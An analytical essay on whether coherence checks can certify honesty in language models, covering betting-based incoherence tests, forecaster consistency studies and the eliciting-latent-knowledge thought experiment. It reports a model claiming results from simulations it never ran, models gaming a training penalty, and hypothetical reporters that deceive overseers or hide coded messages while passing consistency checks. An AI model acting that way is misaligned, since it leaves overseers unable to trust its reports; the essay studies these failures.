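Dragonevskiy proves that the profit available at each level equals the largest incoherence within any one of the permitted groups. This profit never falls as k increases, and the check is complete once the trader can use all the statements. For any fixed k, the check takes polynomial time. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that most of the mathematics is standard. The new proposal is to use these levels to define understanding. A model understands a set of words to degree (k, ε) if no trader at level k can guarantee a profit above ε. This definition is demanding for some purposes but thin for others, since Dragonevskiy accepts that a coherent flat-earther would pass. The requirement uses only the measure of incoherence, so it can be adopted without accepting this definition of understanding.

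Dragonevskiy also adapts a result about chains of reasoning from the philosopher Ernest Adams. Suppose a chatbot deduces a conclusion from five premises and has a credence of 0.95 in each. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so coherence requires a credence of at least 0.75 in the conclusion. This inequality sets only a minimum, so it doesn't support Dragonevskiy's description of overconfidence in a conclusion as exploitable. The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, so a credence of 0.99 would also be coherent unless the chatbot's other credences ruled it out.

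### Learning from authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy proves that a perfect text predictor can be incoherent because of what it learned to predict. In the setup, half of the training text comes from an author who always asserts some statement, and half from an author who always denies it. Each author prefers a different one of two writing styles. The first author uses the first style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the strength of the preference, and the second author uses the second style with the same probability.

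Take ρ = 0.4. The first author then uses the first style 70 percent of the time, and the second author uses it 30 percent of the time. Given text in the first style, the probability that the first author wrote it is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

A perfect predictor therefore gives the statement a credence of 0.7 when a question comes in the first style and 0.3 when it comes in the second. Its credences are coherent within each style, because it would give the denial 0.3 in the first and 0.7 in the second, but they are incoherent across styles because it gives the same statement two different credences.

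A trader can buy one share in the statement at 0.3 and sell one at 0.7. The two payouts cancel whether the statement is true or false, which leaves a profit of 0.4. The theorem gives this profit as ρ, counting one share each way, for a total stake of two shares. But the paper's own definition of exploitability allows a total stake of only one share, so the trader buys half a share and sells half a share, for a profit of ρ/2, or 0.2. This is also the distance from both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.5, the nearest single credence.

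A predictor should use style as evidence about who wrote a text, so one might object that it has done nothing wrong. Dragonevskiy agrees that style is evidence, but replies that users choose their own phrasing, and that asking about a mountain's height in casual English provides no evidence about the mountain. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because standard training rewards the right prediction in each context and never compares predictions across contexts.

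This reply seems right if the two phrasings ask the same question, but it supports the theorem only for pure text prediction. Developers train chatbots further after that stage. The theorem doesn't rule out that this later training closes the gap, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Measuring and training small models

Dragonevskiy tested SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, all open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The questions came from templates about invented objects and about real facts, such as capitals and the heights of mountains. There were several formats, including yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. Dragonevskiy took each model's credence from the probabilities it gave to the possible first tokens of its answer.

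Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to close the project if every model's median exploitability within a format was below 0.05. The highest median was 0.024, so that condition was met. The larger effect appeared only in a later analysis comparing the same statement across the Russian and English formats. The average guaranteed profit was 0.15 for the smallest Qwen model, 0.02 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.06 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.07 for SmolLM3. These results fit the theorem's prediction, though Dragonevskiy notes that matching a pattern after the fact doesn't test the prediction.

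The 7-billion model's incoherence was concentrated in a few subjects. A trader's median profit on negations and paraphrases was zero for capitals, 0.43 for mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths. With two statements and a total stake of one share, the maximum is 0.5, so the model often gave near-certain answers that could not both be right.

Some apparent incoherence came from the measurement. In the first run, the letter for one answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers, so Dragonevskiy discarded that run. With probabilities, as with flat statements, a checker has to read the outputs correctly before concluding that the system is incoherent.

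The training experiments began with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A control group was trained only to answer factual questions. A second group was also penalized by the largest profit a trader could guarantee at level 2, from negations and from the two formats. On new questions, median exploitability for negations was 0.331 in the control group and 0.003 in the second group. Average profit across formats fell from 0.094 to 0.043.

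However, in two of the four runs with the penalty, accuracy on short chains of reasoning fell to chance, while the control group averaged 95 percent. Dragonevskiy found that models avoided the penalty in two ways. One was to give every statement a credence of 0.5, which is coherent for a statement and its negation but gives the user no information. The other was to give extreme credences that were consistent with one another but had little to do with the truth.

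In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added a calibration term, which penalised the squared error of the credence on statements whose truth was known. This time eight of ten runs avoided collapse. Factual accuracy averaged 85 percent, against 83 percent for the controls, while exploitability for negations fell from 0.282 to 0.0015 and profit across formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight of the betting penalty and kept the best checkpoint from each run. Four further runs at the original weight also did well, so the lower weight wasn't essential, but choosing the best checkpoint may explain some of the improvement.

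A follow-up separated the two penalties. The calibration term alone cut exploitability for negations to 0.118, but only the betting penalty narrowed the gap between formats. Dragonevskiy also tried moving an untrained model's credences to the nearest coherent ones after it had answered. Accuracy rose from 53 to 61 percent on negation pairs but fell from 50 to 47 percent on paraphrase pairs. This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which concerns squared error rather than accuracy. Averaging a confident right answer with a more confident wrong one can reduce the total squared error but make both answers wrong.

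Based on the ladder, training at level 2 should have improved results on new examples at level 2 but not at level 3. This prediction was only moderately accurate. As predicted, results on conjunctions didn't clearly improve. But results on chains of comparisons improved in all ten runs of the larger experiment, which suggests that the training affected how the model used particular words as well as particular patterns.

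Results at 7 billion parameters were less stable. With the settings from the smaller model, one of four runs collapsed and another narrowly missed the target for stability. Four more runs with adjusted settings all stayed stable. Dragonevskiy also found that, in the first experiment, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's credences were close to 0 or 1 on most items, including questions about invented objects. Part of its near-perfect coherence within a format therefore came from extreme confidence, since credences near 0 or 1 pass the coherence test whenever they happen to agree. SmolLM3 was more confident about real facts than invented ones, so this pattern may be a feature of the Qwen models rather than an effect of size.

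These experiments can't show how far the problem or the fix extends to the much larger models most people use. Such models often reason at length before answering, and a method that reads credences from the first token would miss any effect of that reasoning. The training also used templates with known logical relations, so we don't know whether a betting penalty would work on ordinary prose, where someone first has to identify which statements are related.

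### One conversation or many

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested much larger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, with questions about stock returns. They showed each of 15 models a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges can combine into 14 events, and the model answered about each event in a separate session. They collected 365,100 answers, covering 100 stock-date pairs and variations on the questions.

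In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the next range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to 0.7833. Using these probabilities as prices, a trader who buys a third of a share in each small range and sells a third of a share in the combined range earns about 0.011 whatever the market does.

Average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. None of the newer closed models did better than GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Among the 15 models tested, the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), but this needn't hold for other models. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain of something implausible,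 such as that all stocks will rise by exactly 150 percent.

Random sampling explains little of this incoherence, though it did explain how two strangers could hear different train times. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95 percent of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only slightly. The wording mattered more, and a single irrelevant remark could multiply the profit several times. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared.

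Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast with questions about politics, technology and other current events. They used ten scenarios to test for each of three faults: probabilities of exhaustive alternatives that didn't add up to 1, an event with a higher probability than another event it entails, and different probabilities for the same event described differently. When each question had its own chat, a trader could exploit more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and fault. In a single dialogue, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

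Whether a model passes can therefore depend on how many conversations one distribution has to cover. A model that fits each new answer to its earlier ones helps someone in a long conversation, but this is weak evidence that it had a coherent view beforehand. Another user who asks the same questions in a different order might get different probabilities that fit together equally well.

### Consistency checks for forecasters

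These checks are especially attractive for long-range forecasts, whose answers won't be known for years. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) designed ten of them in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took 242 questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. Another model turned these into groups of logically related questions. Forecasters based on eight language models then answered each question separately.

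Paleka and colleagues also measured guaranteed profit, but their imaginary trader deals with a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule, so errors near 0 and 1 count for more. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a statement and its negation add up to 1.1, while 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9. With simple shares, both pairs have an exploitability of 0.05. Under the logarithmic rule, the first scores about 0.01 and the second about 0.06, because going from 1 percent to 11 percent is a much bigger change of opinion than going from 50 to 60. Paleka and colleagues count any score of at least 0.01 as a failure, so the rain forecast, at 0.023, would fail.

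The table lists five of the checks and how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each one on the questions from prediction sites. The last two columns show how closely inconsistency on each check tracked forecasting error, measured by the Brier score, across the forecasters.

| Check | What coherence requires | o1-mini failures | Correlation, prediction sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
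| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same number | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P entails Q, Q is at least as probable as P | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" is no more probable than P or Q alone, and at least P + Q − 1 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Conditional | P times "Q, given P" equals "P and Q" | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Of these five checks, the conditional check best predicted accuracy on both sets. Negation was an unreliable predictor, and on the news questions the more accurate forecasters tended to do worse on it. Some of the correlation between consistency and accuracy exists because better models do better at most things. o1-mini is long out of date, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

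Paleka and colleagues then tried to use consistency to improve forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster asked a model several related questions and returned the coherent answers that a trader would bet on. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. They point out that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes three of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase.

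Training for accuracy has had mixed effects on consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve Qwen3-8B's forecasting, then applied the same ten checks. The average violation fell by 15 percent overall and by 75 percent on the "and" check, but rose by 46 percent on the negation check. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a study in which early models made more basic errors, such as predicting that sports records would go both up and down over time.

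### Changing credences when evidence arrives

Credences can be coherent on both Monday and Tuesday even if the change between them makes no sense. Bayes' theorem gives the change that new evidence should produce. For two rival hypotheses, the new ratio of their probabilities should equal the old ratio multiplied by the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If the two hypotheses are the only possibilities and start out equally probable, and the evidence is four times as probable under the first, the ratio becomes 4 to 1 and the first should have a probability of 0.8.

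In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models revise their probabilities as the theorem requires. For 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and conversation history, they used the probabilities a model gave to the evidence to calculate how far its beliefs should have shifted. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between these expected shifts and the actual ones.

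Larger models scored higher. In the Llama 3 family, the coefficient was 0.66 with 1.2 billion parameters and 0.74 with 8 billion. Across five families, the coefficient's correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91. But every model shifted its probabilities too little on average. The slope for the larger Llama model was 0.46, where 1 would be correct. At that slope, evidence that should raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise it only to about 0.65.

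A correlation can't detect this fault by itself. A model that always updated half as far as it should would get a correlation of 1 and still violate Bayes' theorem every time. The study also covered only models that had not been further trained as assistants, and the largest had about 15 billion parameters.

Filbry and colleagues later found that models were much better at updating probabilities when they reasoned step by step. They invented classes of protein, gave models the exact probabilities of various experimental results for each class, and asked for updated credences as results came in. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models strayed far from the correct answers after only a few experiments. Recent models that used it were almost exact when a formula gave the answer.

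A harder version required a numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

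## Why coherence and honesty come apart

An honest system says only what it believes. This differs from requiring a system's statements to fit some coherent state of the world, because a dishonest system can meet that requirement and an honest one can fail it.

### Coherent stories that are false

Philosophers have had a similar argument about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines a coherence theory as one that says a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell objected that there may be more than one coherent body of beliefs. A novelist with enough imagination might invent a past for the world that fits everything we know but differs from the real past. Russell added that the known facts don't rule out that life is one long dream.

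The Philosophers' Magazine calls this the "Bishop Stubbs objection", after an example in Russell's earlier *Philosophical Essays*. William Stubbs, a historian and bishop, died a natural death, but a story in which he was hanged for murder can be coherent. One reply is that a properly coherent system excludes mere fancies and has to include what people have observed and recorded. Applied to the requirement, this reply means counting the records of Stubbs's death as background knowledge, like the prize records in the Murakami example.

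In *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, Candlish and Damnjanovic doubt that any philosopher usually called a coherence theorist held the view Russell attacked. Russell's objection still applies to the requirement.

A liar can keep a false story consistent, as a novelist does. Someone who fakes an expenses claim may check that the dates, receipts and train times agree, while an honest colleague who fills in the form from memory gets a date wrong. A coherence check would then pass the fake claim and might reject the honest one.

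### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible plan and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those plans keep the diamond safe, but others only make it look safe. In Astral Codex Ten's version (*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, 2022), a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photo of it over the lens.

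To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond, the predictor must somehow represent the photo. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of making the reporter's answers match the information in that internal state. "Latent" means that the people asking can't observe the fact themselves.

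The developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would score perfectly on those cases. The direct translator puts the predictor's state into human terms, so in the photo case it reports that the diamond is gone. The human simulator computes what a person would believe after watching the footage, so it reports that the diamond is there. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened. If the people labelling the training cases make a mistake, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces the mistake.

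The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, then offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. One group of proposals relied on the fact that the human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, while the direct translator's answers also depend on what really happened. Perhaps, then, training should reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that defeats this idea. With invented numbers, it works like this:

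1. The reporter works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Suppose this is a 97 percent chance that the diamond is safe, a 2 percent chance that a photo covers the lens, and a 1 percent chance that the diamond on the pedestal is a glass copy.
2. It draws one complete possible world at random, using those probabilities. The predictor's internal state serves as the random seed, the number that determines how the draw comes out.
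3. It answers every question as if that world were the real one.

Suppose in the photo case it draws a world where the diamond is safe. It then says that the diamond is on the pedestal, nothing covers the lens and the thief left with nothing. All of this is true in the world it drew, so a single hypothesis explains every answer, however many questions people ask. Adding the footage to the background knowledge reveals no inconsistency, because every world in the draw fits the footage. Asking again doesn't help either, because the same seed gives the same world. Even a checker who insisted on the best explanation would accept these answers, because the footage best supports a safe diamond.

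The reporter also does well in training. When people can tell what happened, almost all the probability is on the real world, so the draw nearly always picks it. Because the predictor's state differs between a safe vault and a robbed one, the reporter's answers also vary in the way the proposals would reward. But the predictor's information about the photo affects those answers only by changing the seed. With these numbers, the reporter would say the diamond was safe in about 97 percent of robberies that produced such footage.

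Consistency was more useful against a different trick, in which a dishonest reporter turns its answers into a code. Some proposals would reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The reporter could pass information to that system by answering yes or no arbitrarily wherever people were unsure. A consistency rule would stop it from making up each answer separately, but it could still hide the code in its choice of a whole consistent world, for example in claims about the dark side of the moon that have no bearing on its other answers. ARC thought this might be too hard to compute in practice, and counted the possibility as an extra pessimistic assumption. So a coherence requirement may make some kinds of dishonesty harder, though it doesn't rule them out.

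All of these reporters are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues want training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject any method that could produce a bad reporter. They don't show that real training would produce one.

Friedl and colleagues proved theorems about part of the problem. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show how the facts of a situation, an AI system's decisions and its reward affect one another. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the system has that information when it decides. In one example, a system reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements in the reports, but the developers never observe the sunshine directly. The reward can therefore depend only on an evaluator's best guess, so the diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the reward.

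The first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Every system that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions then says what the evaluator believes, even when the system itself believes something else. The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may then produce either an honest system or one that copies the evaluator.

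The second theorem applies only to training that doesn't favour one fully capable system over another. It doesn't rule out methods that inspect a system's internals, and it doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. But adding the requirement to the training wouldn't solve the problem, because if the evaluator's guesses are coherent, a system that copies them is coherent too.

### Answers with no choice behind them

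Unlike the possible-world reporter, which settles on one world, a chatbot can give coherent answers without settling on anything. Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) illustrated this with twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. According to *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026), they argued that a chatbot is better described as a superposition of characters than as one character who has made up its mind. Suppose a chatbot says that its object is alive, smaller than a cat and able to fly. A sparrow or a beetle would explain these answers, but the chatbot may have chosen neither.

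This can happen because an ordinary chatbot carries only the text of the conversation from one turn to the next, so any choice it didn't write down is lost. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. Suppose the conversation so far fits two secret words, and the correct reply to the next guess depends on which one is the secret. If the chatbot sees only the conversation, its probability of giving each reply doesn't depend on which word it supposedly chose.

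Such a chatbot could still avoid contradicting itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a game in which one player guesses the other's five-digit number, which has no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. One simulated host had no secret number. Before each reply, it picked a random number that fitted its earlier answers, scored the guess against it, and forgot it. If three of the four remaining numbers would give a certain score, this host gives that score with probability 3/4, and so would an honest host who had picked a number at random before the game. Games with either host lasted 5.92 guesses on average. A third host always gave whichever score left the most possible numbers, and its games averaged 8.37 guesses.

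All three hosts meet the requirement in every game. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark that includes the game twenty questions, uses a check of this kind. A model fails if it gives a yes or no answer that rules out every remaining word, but it can pass without ever having chosen a word.

A checker can catch a host with no secret by comparing different continuations of the same conversation. Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game of Hangman after four turns and made several copies of it. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, chosen from five that fitted the game so far, including the revealed word. A host with a real secret would confirm the revealed word and reject the other four. This widens the requirement, since one secret has to explain the answers in every copy.

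They also tested a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a medical student tries to diagnose it. The table gives the range of success rates for four open models, each playing 50 games per condition.

| What the model could use | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and all its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
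| The conversation and private notes that it rewrote every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

So models with private reasoning can keep a secret if the software keeps their reasoning, though less reliably in the harder game. The low diagnosis scores in the last two rows come from one model, Qwen3-32B, which tended to give the illness away. Reasoning doesn't help if the service deletes it after every turn, as many services do. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default and that OpenAI lets developers keep it. Even then, the model has to write the secret in its reasoning.

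Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a simpler test. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was, say, 7. They asked only one such question per conversation and ran 200 conversations for each number. If a model picks its number before the question, its rates of answering yes for the ten numbers should add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, they added up to less than 0.05. These models almost always answered no, which is coherent in any one conversation because nine other numbers are still possible. The totals for the five reasoning models ranged from about 0 to 0.64. A total of 1 wouldn't prove that a model had chosen a number, though, since a model that answered yes at random a tenth of the time would also get 1.

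Their second test was a longer game with 60 objects and up to 250 questions about properties such as size and weight. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5 percent of games. Huang and colleagues blame the contradictions mainly on the model not storing its choice of object. But when they told the model its object at every step and gave it the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5 percent. Most of the contradictions must therefore have had another cause, such as mistaken comparisons.

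Consumer products still have this problem. On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number games against ChatGPT Voice. In every game it said it had picked a number, but it contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh guesses. In one game its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. When they guessed 73685, it said only two digits were in the right place. This is a small sample from one account, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the voice product retains its reasoning between turns.

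"I have picked a number" is also a claim, and it's false if the host hasn't picked one. A host that never contradicted itself would still meet the coherence requirement, because everything it said could be explained by its having picked one of the remaining numbers. Kocakir and Ugurdag's solution is to have ordinary software choose the number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the first guess. At the end, the user can check that the revealed number matches the fingerprint.

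Training can also give a model a real secret. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without revealing it. The secret is in the model's weights, so it stays the same from turn to turn. Someone reading a single conversation might be unable to distinguish this model from one that was making up its hints as it went along.

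### Honest speakers who contradict themselves

A historian may believe every claim in their book and still write in the preface that it must contain mistakes. The philosopher David Makinson described this as the paradox of the preface in 1965. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims and the historian is 99 percent sure of each. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the historian should be about 95 percent sure that at least one is false. But no state of the world makes all 300 claims and the preface true, so the book fails the requirement even though the historian is honest. Deleting the preface would make the book pass but the historian less candid.

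The author's credences are coherent, since a single probability distribution can assign 0.99 to each claim and 0.95 to the preface. The conflict appears only when the author states the claims and the preface without these probabilities.

The same kind of conflict arises if an honest answer is defined, as Friedl and colleagues define it, as the one the system considers most probable. Suppose the predictor in the vault is certain that exactly one of three guards opened the door, and gives each guard a probability of one third. If someone asks about each guard in turn, the honest answer is no every time, because each is probably innocent, but the honest answer to whether one of the three did it is yes. These four answers can't all be true. The possible-world reporter would give coherent answers by blaming one guard, chosen at random.

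In 2021, some AI safety researchers suggested looking for inconsistency in models' answers, arguing that a model that contradicts itself must have asserted something it doesn't believe. The preface paradox is a counterexample if being 99 percent sure of something counts as believing it. Even without that paradox, the argument assumes that the model's beliefs are consistent with one another. The corresponding argument about truth doesn't need this assumption, because true statements can't contradict one another.

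People's beliefs often conflict. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He relied on different beliefs on different occasions and didn't put them together. If someone had asked him about all three, he could have answered sincerely and contradicted himself. A system's beliefs might also change between two conflicting answers, so it could have believed each answer when it gave it.

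### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

The 2021 argument also assumes that language models have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of coherence apply to these models at all. They call something irrational if it breaks norms that apply to it, as a person with contradictory beliefs does, and arational if the norms don't apply to it, as with a toaster.

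Hofweber and colleagues' answer depends on what makes an internal state a belief. If you believe you are the head chef of a French restaurant and you aren't, something is wrong with your belief, but nothing is wrong if you only imagine it. A model that has only learned to predict text is supposed to match its training text, so a false picture of the world would not be a defect if it helped the model predict that text better. They conclude that such a model doesn't have beliefs, even if it represents the world internally.

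Coherence isn't part of its job either, since the training text contains contradictions. Humans, by contrast, learn from a world that contains none.

Further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, because being true can become part of what the model's internal states are for. Those states can then count as beliefs, and contradictory ones are defective. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect.

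They acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is the human simulator problem again. If training only makes a model's states match its raters' opinions, and the raters disagree with one another, it's unclear why those states would have to be coherent.

Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's credence in a statement. They ask the model whether the statement is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways it could agree, and divide by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing. If a model would agree with probability 0.45, disagree with probability 0.05 and otherwise avoid the question, its credence is 0.9. This works for testing coherence, but it can't detect dishonesty because it treats every answer as sincere. By this measure, the possible-world reporter would be almost certain that the stolen diamond was on its pedestal. Hofweber and colleagues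 say the definition won't work for models that have learned to lie.

A chatbot that contradicts itself has said something false, whether or not these norms apply to it. The norms affect only whether the contradiction is also a sign of irrationality or dishonesty.

### What coherence an honest system needs

A weaker version of the requirement does follow from honesty, if the system's credences are coherent. Suppose the system flatly asserts only statements to which it gives a credence above some threshold t, and suppose N of its statements can't all be true. At least one of them is false in every state of the world, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. Each of those probabilities is less than 1 − t, so

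N × (1 − t) > 1, or N > 1/(1 − t).

If a system's threshold is 0.95, N must be more than 20. The system could write the history book and its preface, which together make 301 statements, but it could never assert both train times or all three statements about age. A system that asserts whatever it thinks more likely than not has a threshold of 0.5, so N must be at least 3. It could not assert both train times, but it could give all four answers about the guards.

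The full condition requires at least one probability distribution that gives every flat statement a probability above the threshold. A flat statement then works like a stated probability range from 0.95 to 1. The statements must also come from the same time, or at least from a period in which the system's probabilities didn't change.

A system with incoherent credences can be honest without following even this weaker rule, because a faithful report of incoherent credences is incoherent too. Many of the models in the betting tests had incoherent credences, at least across separate conversations. When a system breaks the rule, we can't tell from its statements alone whether it said something it didn't believe or honestly reported beliefs that conflict.

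## Choosing among explanations: the most probable or the most illuminating

Under the stricter version of the requirement, a statement passes only if it is true according to the best explanation of all the available evidence. To apply that version, a checker needs to know what makes one explanation better than another.

*Inference to the Best Explanation* (Lipton, 2000) distinguishes two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the most probable one given all the evidence, while the loveliest is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. For example, saying that smoking opium makes people sleepy because opium has a dormitive power, meaning a power to cause sleep, is almost certainly correct but explains very little. An elaborate conspiracy theory may be improbable but would explain a great deal if it were true.

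A theory of inference should describe how people decide what is likely. Scientists do infer the hypothesis they think is most likely, but saying so isn't enough. Lipton compares it to saying that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals, which may be true but doesn't help anyone who wants to cook like them. He proposes that people use loveliness as a guide to what is likely.

### A citation that a search cannot find

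Suppose a chatbot cites a paper that a search of a large index doesn't find. The paper may be real and the search missed it, or the chatbot may have invented it. The citation meets the basic requirement because a world that contains the paper is coherent.

To find the likeliest explanation, the checker needs some numbers. Let 80 percent of the chatbot's citations be genuine, and let the search miss 5 percent of genuine papers and all invented ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the paper is genuine after the failed search is

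(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.24 = 1/6.

The probability that the citation was invented is now 5/6, so a checker who insisted on the most probable explanation would reject it. If the index were poor and the search missed 40 percent of genuine papers, the probability that this one is genuine would be about 62 percent, and the same checker would accept it. Most of the checker's effort goes into finding these numbers, and the rule of choosing the most probable explanation doesn't help with that.

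People often explain an invented citation by saying that the model hallucinated. This is much like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The hallucination explanation is very probably correct, because it says little more than that the model produced a false citation, but it doesn't help anyone predict which other citations are false.

A more illuminating explanation might be that the chatbot combined the author of one real paper with the title of another. A checker can test this by searching for the author and the title separately. If half of the chatbot's invented citations arise this way, this explanation has a probability of 5/12, compared with 5/6 for the general explanation that the chatbot invented the citation. A specific explanation can never be more probable than a general one that it entails, so a checker who always preferred the more probable explanation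 would stop at "the model hallucinated".

Lipton's treatment of opium avoids this problem. An account of how opium acts on the nervous system doesn't compete with the statement that opium causes sleep, so a scientist can accept both. The checker can likewise believe that the chatbot hallucinated and that it did so by combining two papers. The checker needs only the probability that the citation was invented to decide whether to accept it. The lovelier explanation helps the checker decide what else to doubt.

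### Explaining a difference

Many requests for an explanation involve a comparison. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. According to Lipton, a good explanation of why one thing happened rather than another cites a cause that made the difference. Smith's untreated syphilis may explain why he developed paresis, a form of partial paralysis, when Jones, who didn't have syphilis, stayed well. It can't explain why Smith developed paresis and Doe didn't, if Doe also had untreated syphilis.

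Lipton's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who investigated childbed fever at a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s. The disease was much more common in one of the hospital's two wards. Semmelweis considered epidemic influences in the surrounding districts, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. Each could have caused fever, but none explained the difference between the wards. He then realised that medical students were going straight from autopsies to examining women, and only in the ward with more fever. He inferred that the students were infecting the women. He made the students disinfect their hands, and deaths in that ward fell. His hypothesis explained both the difference between the wards and the fall in deaths after the disinfecting began.

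A checker can use the same method on citations. Suppose a chatbot gives ten citations in one answer and a search finds only nine of them. "The model hallucinates" applies equally to all ten, so it doesn't explain why only the tenth failed. If the nine papers are famous and the tenth is on an obscure subject, the training data may have contained less about that subject. The checker could test this by asking for more citations on famous and obscure subjects and comparing the failure rates. If the chatbot was working from supplied documents, the checker could instead remove one and see what changes.

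### What makes an explanation lovely

Lipton accepts that his proposal faces three challenges. Its defenders have to identify the virtues that make an explanation lovely, show that people generally judge lovelier explanations to be likelier, and show that people do so because those explanations are lovelier.

His candidate virtues of an explanation are scope (it covers more kinds of phenomena), precision (it covers them more exactly), mechanism (it describes how the cause works), unification (it connects facts that seemed unrelated) and simplicity (it simplifies the overall picture). He concedes that philosophers have no uncontroversial analysis of unification or simplicity. The same explanation can look simple in one formulation and complex in another.

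Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that anyone can complete the list. Philosophers disagree about whether explaining something means deriving it from a law, citing its cause or unifying it with other facts, and Norton finds no common core in these accounts. Attempts to define a better explanation also tend to introduce terms that themselves need defining. Paul Thagard, for example, proposed three criteria: how many classes of facts a theory explains, how few extra assumptions it needs, and how closely it resembles established explanations. But he had no exact way to count classes of facts, and he left open how to trade the criteria off, even though they can conflict when a theory needs more assumptions to explain more classes of facts.

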